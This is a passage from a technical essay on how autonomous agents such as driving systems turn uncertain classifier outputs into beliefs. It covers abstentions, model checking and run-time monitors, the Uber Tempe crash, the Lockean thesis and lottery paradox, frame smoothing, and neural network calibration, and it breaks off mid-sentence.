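The search robot of Dennis and colleagues has the same fault in a published program. Its sensors can report a person, but they have no way to report that a square is empty. The robot works that out for itself:

1. The robot believes it is at a square and does not believe there is a human there.
2. It adds the belief that the square is `empty` and moves on to a square it has not checked.
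3. A square that it believes to be empty no longer counts as unchecked, so the robot does not go back.
4. When there is no square left that it does not believe to be empty, it concludes that the whole area is empty and that it can leave.

If the detector abstains when a survivor is present, step 2 replaces the missing belief with an explicit false one, `empty`. A later plan that tests for `empty` cannot check whether a sensor reported it.

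Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. This holds even as the robot drives away from the human. Their stronger result, that the robot actually finds the human, does not apply here because it assumes correct sensors, and an abstention violates that assumption just as a wrong prediction does.

A programmer could repair step 1 by requiring a positive report, such as `no_human`, before the robot marks a square. But then the robot would stay where it is if the detector kept abstaining. The repaired program would therefore fail the test that the robot eventually visits every square if it never believes it sees a human. The original program passes because it treats a missing report as `no_human`.

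The cruise-control agent of Ferrando and colleagues uses a safer predicate. It accelerates only if it believes `safe`, and when it loses that belief it brakes, unless the driver is already braking. An abstention about safety therefore leads to caution, even under a closed-world reading. But the agent also tests `~driver_brakes`, so if the pedal sensor fails silently, the agent assumes the driver is not braking.

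### An explicit unknown that the vehicle ignored

An explicit unknown helps only if the vehicle responds to it cautiously. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a vehicle that did not. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. The vehicle's software was not a BDI agent, but it sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown.

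The software assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It counted the object as a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the vehicle's path.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, a laser scanner, classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds. The label then switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times and became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it again predicted that she would not move.

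At 45 mph, the vehicle covered about 20 metres per second, so it was roughly 100 metres away when the lidar first labelled her unknown. At the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 30 metres, or a little over 40 if the braking built up as gradually as the system required. A plan to slow down for unknown objects near the road would have left plenty of time to stop. It would also have slowed the vehicle for many harmless objects, and Uber's engineers were already worried about needless braking.

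### What an explicit unknown costs the verifier

A GWENDOLEN programmer could give the vehicle these plans, with the most urgent first:

```
+!drive : { B obstacle }         <- stop;
+!drive : { B obstacle_unknown } <- slow, look_again;
+!drive : { B clear, B path }    <- follow_path;
+!drive : { B clear }            <- stop;
```

When `obstacle` and `path` could only be present or absent, there were four combinations to check. If the perception layer can assert, deny or leave open each statement, there are nine:

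| | Path | No path | Path unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obstacle** | stop | stop | stop |
| **No obstacle** | follow the path | stop | stop |
| **Obstacle unknown** | slow, look again | slow, look again | slow, look again |

Allowing "unknown" as a third value raises the number of combinations for n statements from 2ⁿ to 3ⁿ. With twenty statements, that is about 3.5 billion instead of about one million. Engineers can limit the increase by allowing "unknown" only for statements whose values come from a network. If five of the twenty come from networks and the rest from reliable switches, there are about eight million combinations.

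The number is larger still if the model checker is not told how the beliefs are related. In GWENDOLEN, `obstacle`, `clear` and `obstacle_unknown` are three separate beliefs. A simulation that supplies them at random produces eight subsets for one question and 64 for two, including subsets in which the road is both blocked and clear. Leaving out `obstacle_unknown` and treating the absence of the other two beliefs as unknown reduces the 64 to 16, but then a failed camera again looks the same as an abstention.

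The extra work makes it possible to prove something about abstentions:

□( B(car, obstacle_unknown) ⇒ ◇( A(car, slow) ∨ ¬B(car, obstacle_unknown) ) )

The model checker can test whether the car, whenever it does not know if there is an obstacle, eventually slows down or is no longer uncertain. An agent that ignores `obstacle_unknown` and drives on fails this test, and the model checker returns a counterexample in which the perception layer keeps abstaining forever.

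### Looking again, slowing down and asking for help

Looking again is the easiest response, but it takes time and needs a new image, because the same network gives the same image the same score. Uber's software had an "action suppression" feature that held back emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard again or the human operator took over. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that in the Tempe crash, this second began when the vehicle was about a second away from the woman, so the delay used up almost all the remaining distance.

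Slowing down gives the agent more time and can also resolve the abstention without a new score, because the threshold for `clear` depends on speed. If the threshold is 0.0002 at motorway speed and 0.02 at walking pace, a score of 0.01 is undecided at motorway speed but low enough for `clear` at walking pace.

A second sensor can supply an estimate that the first cannot, if the software keeps that estimate. In Tempe, the radar had already estimated the woman's speed when the lidar detected an unknown object whose speed it could not determine. The software then predicted that this object would stay still.

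The agent can also ask a person. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. This works badly when many vehicles are unsure at once. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Their requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

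An average abstention rate would not have predicted this backlog, because the power cut caused many cars to send the same query at the same time. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

The person can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended, but the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past without a crash. The car was right to stop, and the answer replaced its doubt with a false belief. A proof that assumes the sensors are correct would also have to assume that the assistants' answers are correct.

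Stopping is the last resort, and how safe it is depends on where the vehicle stops. A delivery robot can wait on a pavement for an hour, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

### Waiting for an answer that never comes

In GWENDOLEN, the instruction `*safe` suspends an intention until the agent believes `safe`. The cruise-control agent uses it when it wants to accelerate but does not believe that this is safe. If the agent never comes to believe `safe`, the intention stays suspended. If all of the agent's intentions are suspended, the agent sleeps until something changes.

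A stationary vehicle can easily get stuck this way, because it keeps taking nearly the same picture of the same object and the network keeps abstaining.

Dennis and colleagues ran into this problem with a second robot, which lifts rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. They could not prove that the robot ever believes the person is free, because that report might never come, but they proved that once it believes a person is at a given place, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. To prove more, they had to assume that whenever the robot forms this intention, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

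For the vehicle, the corresponding assumption would be that the perception layer always decides eventually, which no engineer can promise. A timer is easier to rely on. If the agent receives the belief `waited_too_long` after ten seconds and has a plan to pull over and call for help, a proof that it doesn't wait forever depends on the timer rather than the network.

### A forensic agent that falls back on rules

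Few published BDI agents have fallback plans for an uncertain classifier. The forensic agent of Deconto and colleagues has them. It accepts confident predictions from a random forest and otherwise applies hand-written rules or abstains. Its beliefs include the confidence and the state of the sensors, and it logs both for each decision, along with the plan and the time, so that an investigator can check the decision later.

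To test the agent, Deconto and colleagues deleted sensor readings at random and simulated periods in which sensors were out of service. They report these results for ten runs:

| Run | Interventions | Right | Wrong | Errors by the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | 199 | 28 | 133 |
| 2 | 202 | 149 | 53 | 95 |
| 3 | 233 | 159 | 74 | 133 |
| 4 | 240 | 182 | 58 | 96 |
| 5 | 236 | 187 | 49 | 115 |
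| 6 | 223 | 163 | 60 | 87 |
| 7 | 206 | 152 | 54 | 76 |
| 8 | 228 | 171 | 57 | 123 |
| 9 | 143 | 108 | 35 | 50 |
| 10 | 218 | 166 | 52 | 97 |

Over all ten runs, the agent was right in 1,636 of 2,156 interventions. The forest made 1,005 errors in total, so the forest's own prediction was already right in at least 631 of those 1,636 cases. The other 520 interventions were wrong, and some may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the table does not establish how much the rules improved accuracy overall.

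It does show that a fallback rule has an error rate, here about one in four. Once the rule's answer is in the belief base, a guard that tests only the answer treats it like any other belief. Deconto and colleagues do not report how often the agent abstained. A vehicle that abstains still has to act, whereas an investigator can accept "unknown" as a final answer.

### Simulated environments and their monitors

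Whether a proof covers abstentions depends on the beliefs that the simulated environment supplies during model checking. Dennis calls an environment unstructured if it adds and removes beliefs entirely at random. An unstructured environment includes every combination of beliefs, including the one in which the agent believes neither `obstacle` nor `clear`. A structured environment leaves out combinations that the engineer thinks will not occur, which makes the search smaller.

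Ferrando and colleagues compared the two using their cruise-control agent, which receives four beliefs: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. They wanted to prove that once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes this again or is braking. For the structured environment, they assumed that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. As stated, these assumptions allow ten of the sixteen possible combinations of beliefs.

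| Environment | States explored | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 4,906 | 32:17 |
| Structured | 1,677 | 8:22 |

The structured proof took about a quarter of the time, but it holds only if drivers behave as assumed. Ferrando and colleagues demonstrated the risk by changing the program so that the driver could always override it. The new program failed the test in the unstructured environment but passed in the structured one. They could make the car crash in a motorway simulator by accelerating when it was unsafe.

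Their remedy is a run-time monitor. The engineer writes the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that defines which sequences of events may occur. Software turns this formula into both the simulated environment for the proof and a monitor for the running vehicle. The monitor receives an event whenever the perception side adds or removes a belief or the agent acts. If the formula does not allow the event, the monitor reports a violation, as it did when the simulated driver accelerated unsafely. The vehicle can then log the event, hand control to a person or switch to a fail-safe mode. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) added a more readable language for writing the assumptions and also tested the method on a simulated Mars rover.

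An engineer can exclude abstentions from a structured environment by accident. Assuming that the agent always holds exactly one of `obstacle` and `clear` leaves no room for a network that cannot decide. The safer assumption is that it never holds both. With that assumption, a monitor would respond to perception errors as follows:

| Perception error | What the monitor receives | Violation reported? |
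|---|---|---|
| An obstacle is there, but the perception layer asserts `clear` | `clear` added | no |
| A shadow is there, but the perception layer asserts `obstacle` | `obstacle` added | no |
| The perception layer abstains over an obstacle and adds no belief | nothing, or the removal of an earlier belief | no |
| The perception layer asserts both | `obstacle` and `clear` added | yes |

The monitor compares beliefs with one another and with the agent's actions, but not with the actual road. It can detect that two beliefs contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. In the cruise-control example, a false alarm that removes `safe` while the driver is accelerating produces the same kind of violation as a reckless driver. The monitor gives no warning when a confident mistake fits the assumptions. A missed obstacle usually does fit them, because a vehicle that believes `clear` and follows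 the path is behaving as it should according to the proof.

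## Can facts accepted one by one be relied on together and over time?

A guard often tests several beliefs at once. The path-following plan requires both `clear` and `path`, and a plan for overtaking might require ten beliefs about lanes, markings and other vehicles. The perception layer accepts each fact separately, but overtaking is safe only if all ten are true at the same time.

### Ten beliefs in one guard

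Suppose each of the ten facts is 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If no two are ever false together, their chances of being false add up to 10 × 5% = 50%, so all ten are true half the time. If they are always false together, all ten are true 95% of the time.

The search robot from the previous section is close to the worst case. It believes that each of nine squares is empty and concludes that the whole area is empty. Only one person is trapped, so at most one of those beliefs can be wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chances add up to 45%, so there is a 55% chance that the area is empty when the robot leaves.

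Cost-based thresholds have the same problem. Suppose the perception layer divides the road ahead into ten cells and asserts `clear` for each cell where the probability of an obstacle is 0.002 or less. If all ten are at 0.002, the chance of an obstacle in at least one of them is about 2%. A missed obstacle has a loss of 100, so driving on has an expected loss of 2, ten times the loss from abstaining. The engineer can correct this by dividing the allowed risk by the number of cells, which lowers the threshold to 0.0002. This keeps the total risk within 0.002 however the cells depend on one another, and assuming independence would allow only a slightly higher threshold.

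### The Lockean thesis

Philosophers have long argued about the rule that one should believe whatever is probable enough. Richard Foley named it the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* presents it as the claim that believing a statement is rational exactly when sufficient confidence in it is rational. Douven and Rott's *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs* lists proposed thresholds for sufficient confidence from about 0.62 to 0.99.

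The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, with one threshold for every situation, from a weak version, in which the context sets the threshold. A perception layer with a fixed threshold of 0.8 follows the strong version, while one whose threshold for `clear` changes with the vehicle's speed follows the weak version.

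The thesis causes a problem even for a single image. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent that follows it believes that the first image does not show a shadow (1 − 0.17 = 0.83) and that it does not show a clear road (1 − 0.06 = 0.94). Together, these beliefs leave only an obstacle, but the agent does not believe `obstacle` because 0.77 is below the threshold. Its beliefs are not closed under conjunction, which means it can believe each of two statements without believing that both are true.

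### The lottery and the preface

Kyburg showed in 1961 that this gap leads to a paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone with a threshold of 0.99 therefore believes of every ticket that it will lose. If they also accept the conjunction, they believe all the tickets will lose, although they know one will win. Raising the threshold does not help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction.

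The same problem could arise if a radar reports one object ahead but cannot tell which of 500 cells it is in. Each cell then has a probability of 1/500, or 0.002, of containing the object, which is just low enough for the cell to count as `clear`. The belief base now contains `object_ahead` and 500 beliefs that a cell is clear, so a plan whose guard tests all 500 beliefs lets the vehicle drive on.

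Kyburg's own answer was to give up closure under conjunction. Silva describes this as a common response and explains its appeal with an example. If twelve independent claims are each 90% likely, the probability that all twelve are true is only about 28%.

A guard that tests many beliefs together has the same effect as the closure that Kyburg gave up, even though an agent program seems to follow his advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief base is typically not closed under logical consequence, and a GWENDOLEN agent doesn't infer that the whole road is clear unless a programmer writes a rule for it. But a guard that tests 500 beliefs lets the plan run in exactly the cases where the agent, with such a rule, would have inferred their conjunction.

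Other philosophers tried to forbid the troublesome beliefs instead. In 2002, Douven proposed withholding belief from statements that are each probable but undermine one another, such as the claims that each of the 500 cells is clear. If 499 of them are clear, the object must be in the last one. An example Korb published in 1992 defeats such proposals. With a large enough lottery, anyone can build such a set around any uncertain statement, so the rule would forbid every uncertain belief.

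In the preface paradox, an author believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. In Silva's version, someone has 1,000 independent memories of the past year and knows that their memory is good but imperfect. Similarly, if a vehicle's log contains 1,000 independent `clear` beliefs and each is 99.8% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 14%. An engineer reading the log can reasonably rely on any one of them and still expect a mistake somewhere.

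Even without closure, the thesis has a problem with beliefs that are probable for purely statistical reasons, which Silva also discusses. A perception layer that always asserts `clear` because obstacles are rare produces such beliefs. They can be probable enough to pass the 0.002 cut while carrying no information about this particular stretch of road.

### Stability theory and its price

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, keeps closure under conjunction and makes each belief harder to acquire. In Douven and Rott's formulation, an agent believes A only if

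Pr(A | B) > θ

for every B that has a non-zero probability and that the agent does not believe to be false. In other words, A has to stay above the threshold θ whatever the agent might still learn.

To find such beliefs, one looks for the smallest group S of possibilities for which

Pr(outside S) < (1 − θ)/θ × Pr(least likely member of S)

The agent then believes whatever is true throughout S. If two statements are both true throughout S, so is their conjunction, and closure holds.

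This resolves the radar example. All 500 cells are equally likely, so leaving even one out of S puts too much probability outside it. The agent believes only that the object is somewhere ahead and does not assert `clear` for any cell.

The drawback is that the agent may believe very little. In the earlier example of ten independent facts, each 95% likely, with θ at 0.9, the agent cannot rule out that exactly one of the first two facts is false, in which case each of the two would be only 50% likely. The same applies to every other pair. The strongest belief the agent can still hold is that at least one of the ten facts is true.

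Lin and Kelly proposed a more generous rule that also preserves closure. It discards every possibility whose probability is no more than (1 − θ)/θ times that of the most likely one. For the ten facts, the three rules give these results:

| Rule, with θ = 0.9 | Believes each fact? | Believes that all ten are true? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean thesis | yes | no |
| Lin and Kelly | yes | yes, at a probability of 60% |
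| Stability theory | no | no |

Lin and Kelly's rule is the worst of the three for the vehicle, which would overtake with a 40% chance that something is wrong.

Douven and Rott measured how sceptical each rule is by generating random probability distributions. With 1,000 possibilities and θ at 0.9, stability theory allowed an uncertain belief in only about 12% of the distributions, while the other two rules allowed one in practically all of them. Rott had already suggested in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life.

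Random distributions are a poor model of a classifier, though, because a trained network often gives one class most of the probability. When S contains a single class with probability p, the condition on S simplifies to p > θ, which is the ordinary threshold rule. For one image and its top class, stability theory therefore accepts the same answers as the threshold rule, including confident mistakes. With θ at 0.8, both rules accept "shadow" for the dark image. They differ when a guard combines the answers to many separate questions.

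A programmer could avoid the paradoxes by comparing the probability of the whole guard with a single threshold, but this requires the joint probability of the guard's beliefs, which their separate scores do not determine.

### Multiplying two calibrated scores

Santillana proves how wrong it can be to multiply scores as if they were independent. VX-One, the small network that classifies files and traffic, has several outputs called heads, which answer different questions. Suppose one head always gives event A a probability of 0.5, another always gives event B 0.5, and each event happens half the time. Both heads are perfectly calibrated, and multiplying their scores gives a probability of 0.25 that both events happen.

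| Relation between A and B | True probability of both | Product of the scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| always happen together | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| never happen together | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An error of 0.25 is the largest possible for two perfectly calibrated heads, and it can also occur in the estimated probability that at least one of the events happens. Each head's calibration error is zero, so no formula that uses only those errors could detect the problem. Santillana considers the case where A and B are the same event realistic, because two heads may be estimating the same thing. For example, a camera network and a lidar network on the vehicle might both estimate whether there is an obstacle.

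VX-One's controller therefore combines only yes-or-no decisions and never multiplies probabilities from different heads. This avoids a misleading number, but the combination can still be wrong. If two decisions are each right 95% of the time, both are right between 90% and 95% of the time. With ten such decisions, all ten are right between 50% and 95% of the time. To find out where a particular guard lies in that range, an engineer has to count how often all its beliefs were true at once on test drives.

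### Smoothing beliefs over time

Each belief also has to stay stable from one camera frame to the next, or the vehicle stops and starts whenever the classifier's scores cross the threshold.

Hysteresis reduces this flicker by using a lower threshold for withdrawing a belief than for asserting it. Frame voting asserts the belief only if at least k of the last n frames support it. A filter combines the scores of several frames, for example by averaging them, and then applies the threshold. The table applies these methods to six frames of an object that comes into view and then disappears. The frames before the first one also scored 0.30.

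| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for obstacle | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Single threshold of 0.8 | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Hysteresis: assert at 0.8, withdraw below 0.5 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| At least two of the last three frames at 0.8 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Average of the last three frames at 0.8 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

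Hysteresis reacts at once and keeps the belief steady, but it can preserve a belief that is no longer true. This is acceptable for `obstacle`, because an outdated belief only makes the vehicle stop for longer. It would be dangerous for `clear`, which the agent should drop at the first sign of doubt. Voting and averaging react two frames later here, and at ten frames a second, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels four metres in that time.

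A Bayesian filter accumulates evidence by turning each score into odds and multiplying the odds, instead of averaging the scores. If it starts from even odds, three frames that each score 0.77 give odds of about 37 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. The filter therefore asserts `obstacle`, although no single frame reached 0.8.

The multiplication is valid only if each frame provides new evidence. The dark image, which shows a real obstacle, scored 0.11, so the perception layer rightly abstained. After three such frames of the same badly lit object, the filter arrives at a probability of 0.0019. This is below the lower cut of 0.002, so the perception layer falsely asserts `clear`.

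### When errors repeat

Suppose the network raises a false alarm in 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, this produces six false `obstacle` beliefs a minute. Requiring three alarms in a row makes these false beliefs much rarer if the errors are independent. The chance of three false alarms in a row is then 0.01³, or one in a million, and the vehicle stops for nothing about once in 28 hours.

But whatever caused the first error, such as a shadow or a reflection, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each error repeats in the next frame with probability 0.8, the chance of three errors in a row is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%. That is 6,400 times the chance if errors were independent.

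The false alarms now come in runs that last five frames on average. About 1.2 runs start each minute, and 64% of them last at least three frames. The vote therefore removes only about a third of the false stops and leaves roughly one every 78 seconds. Getting the chance down to one in a million would take 43 frames in a row, or 4.3 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 86 metres.

The NTSB's accident report on the Uber crash in Tempe describes a safety function in the Volvo that worked on a similar principle. The function was meant to detect the car running off the road, and it triggered once measurements such as the roll rate had passed a threshold three times within a short period. In the crash, it triggered 1.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB attributed the trigger to the car's second contact with the pedestrian, not to a departure from the road.

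Voting can also cause misses. If the network recognises a real obstacle in 90% of frames and its errors are independent, a rule that requires three detections in a row finds the obstacle in only 73% of three-frame sequences. A rule that requires two detections out of three finds it in 97%, and still cuts independent false alarms from 1% to about 0.03%.

Any delay also breaks an assumption in the proof about the vehicle, that the agent believes `obstacle` whenever there is one. With voting, this is false for at least the first frame or two. The engineer would have to assume that the agent forms the belief within a fixed time, and then show that enough distance remains to stop. The original property is too weak for this because ◇ means only "eventually", so a vehicle that stops after the collision still satisfies it.

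### How changing labels misled the Uber vehicle

In Tempe, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it changed her label. Until it had new ones, it could predict her path only from the usual goal of objects with that label. The NTSB reconstructed the full sequence of labels and predictions from the vehicle's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
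| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the left lane and still, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

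The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path and it was too late to steer around her. The car struck her at 39 mph.

Hysteresis or voting on the label would have prevented some of the resets, but a steady label was not enough. The label "bicycle" lasted for more than a second, and for nearly all of that time the software predicted that she would ride along the left lane, as a cyclist normally would. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only by using the speed of an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which the NTSB attributed to a design that did not consider jaywalkers.

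The software could have slowed the car without the right label for the woman, because her successive positions showed an object moving towards the car's lane. "Something is approaching our lane" is at least as probable as "a cyclist is approaching our lane", so a perception layer can accept the first statement without yet accepting the second. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the revised software would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

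The car also had two possible safeguards against a perception error. One was Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The other safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show and looked at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch less closely when a system usually works. The software's good record on earlier drives made the operator less likely to be watching when it failed, so her errors were not independent of the software's.

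## How closely does a network's confidence match its accuracy?

The cuts at 0.002 and 0.8 follow from the losses only if scores are accurate probabilities, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of an obstacle. Researchers have tested this for many networks, mostly on inputs that resemble the training data, such as clear daytime scenes for a detector trained on them. The results differ widely between networks and also depend on how accuracy is compared with confidence.

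### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration formally. Let Y be the true class of an input, Ŷ the class that the network predicts and P̂ its confidence. The network is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

Researchers can only estimate how closely confidence matches accuracy, because a test set may contain only one prediction with a confidence of, say, 0.8137, and that prediction is either right or wrong. They therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots this share against confidence. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident network's below it, and an underconfident network's above it.

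Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. For 1,000 predictions in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

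| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 440 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.065. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.08. This network is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, but the ECE does not show the direction of any gap.

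The result also depends on the width of the bins. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin, and a narrow bin may hold so few predictions that it shows an error even when the network is perfectly calibrated. If such a network makes four predictions in a bin, each with a confidence of 0.8, their accuracy can be 0.75 or 1 but not 0.8, and the average gap is about 0.16. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of one type of network and found that the more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

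### Image classifiers, from overconfident to underconfident

Guo and colleagues surprised many researchers in 2017 by showing that the networks of the time were much worse calibrated than older ones. LeNet, a small network with five layers, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. Deeper networks were more accurate but overconfident. With 15 bins, the errors on the CIFAR photographs were:

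| Network | ECE on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ECE on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 16.5% |

On ImageNet, a DenseNet had a calibration error of 6.3% and a ResNet had one of 5.5%. Poor calibration could go unnoticed on an easy task. A ResNet that misread only 2% of photographs of house numbers had a calibration error of 0.4%.

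Guo and colleagues traced the overconfidence partly to training. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, further training lowered the error rate on test images from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became less accurate.

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues examined 180 models from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Some of the newest and most accurate designs, such as the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated. The amount of training data did not explain this. They pretrained one network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its calibration error after temperature scaling, a simple recalibration method, was about 0.018 each time. They suspected that the architecture mattered more.

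*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) contradicts this for a still newer generation of networks. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. The newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. The ranking changed on four collections of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation.

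Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage where safety matters. That holds for a vehicle that slows down when its perception layer abstains. But underconfidence makes the agent from the third section more dangerous. That agent follows the path whenever it lacks the belief `obstacle`, and with an underconfident network, fewer real obstacles reach a score of 0.8.

Calibration is only one property of a good classifier. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks that could abstain for a fixed penalty. The first was more accurate by eight percentage points, and the second had an expected calibration error lower by 0.009. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. The comparison is lopsided, but it is a reason not to choose a network by calibration error alone.

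ECE can also be low because the test data are too similar to the training data. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026), four classifiers had an ECE between 0.023 and 0.038 when no patient appeared in both sets, and between 0.003 and 0.009 when scans from the same patient could appear in both. Neighbouring frames from a vehicle's camera are at least as similar as scans of one patient, so an engineer should put all the frames from a drive in the same set.

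### Object detectors and the people they miss

A vehicle usually needs a detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images and tested them on 3,563 others. They counted a detection as correct if its class was right and its box overlapped the real object's box by more than half. The table gives the detectors' calibration errors and their results for people.

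| Detector | ECE | Share of people found | Share of "person" detections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 45% | 69% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 54% | 74% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 55% | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 59% | 35% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 55% | 34% |

The YOLO detectors were far better calibrated than the other two, but the best-calibrated one found the fewest people, missing more than half of them. DETR was the least accurate overall, so its high ECE may partly reflect poor training rather than its design.

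ECE cannot measure these misses because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, a missed object has no confidence score. A low ECE is therefore no evidence for the proof's assumption that the network misses no obstacles.

Another problem mentioned in the review is that detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero. Suppose a detector outputs 9,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, of which 90 are right, and 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 700 are right. The first group is perfectly calibrated and makes up 90% of the boxes, so the ECE is only 0.02, about the same as for the YOLO detectors. But a perception layer with a confidence threshold of 0.8 receives only the second group, where the confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

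The obvious remedy is to discard the boxes below the threshold before measuring anything. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies that do this, one by Oksuz and colleagues and one by Kuzucu and colleagues. Kuzucu's group found that common test procedures measure accuracy and calibration on different sets of detections, and evaluated both on the detections that a deployed system would keep.

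A detector reports objects but, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes, gives no probability that a region is empty, so there is no probability to calibrate for the belief `clear`. Treating the detector's confidence scores as pixel probabilities works only for single pixels. For boxes of size 1,000, where a pixel has size 1, two detectors had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.99. Multiplying the pixels' probabilities as if they were independent makes almost any large region look occupied. For example, if 1,000 pixels are each 99% likely to be empty, the region gets a 0.004% chance of being empty.

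### Asking a vision-language model whether the road is clear

A vision-language model takes an image and a question in ordinary words, so an engineer could ask it, "Is there an obstacle ahead?" The POPE benchmark consists of such questions about everyday photographs, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

To get a score, the engineer can use the probabilities of the first token, the piece of text with which the answer begins. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses the formula

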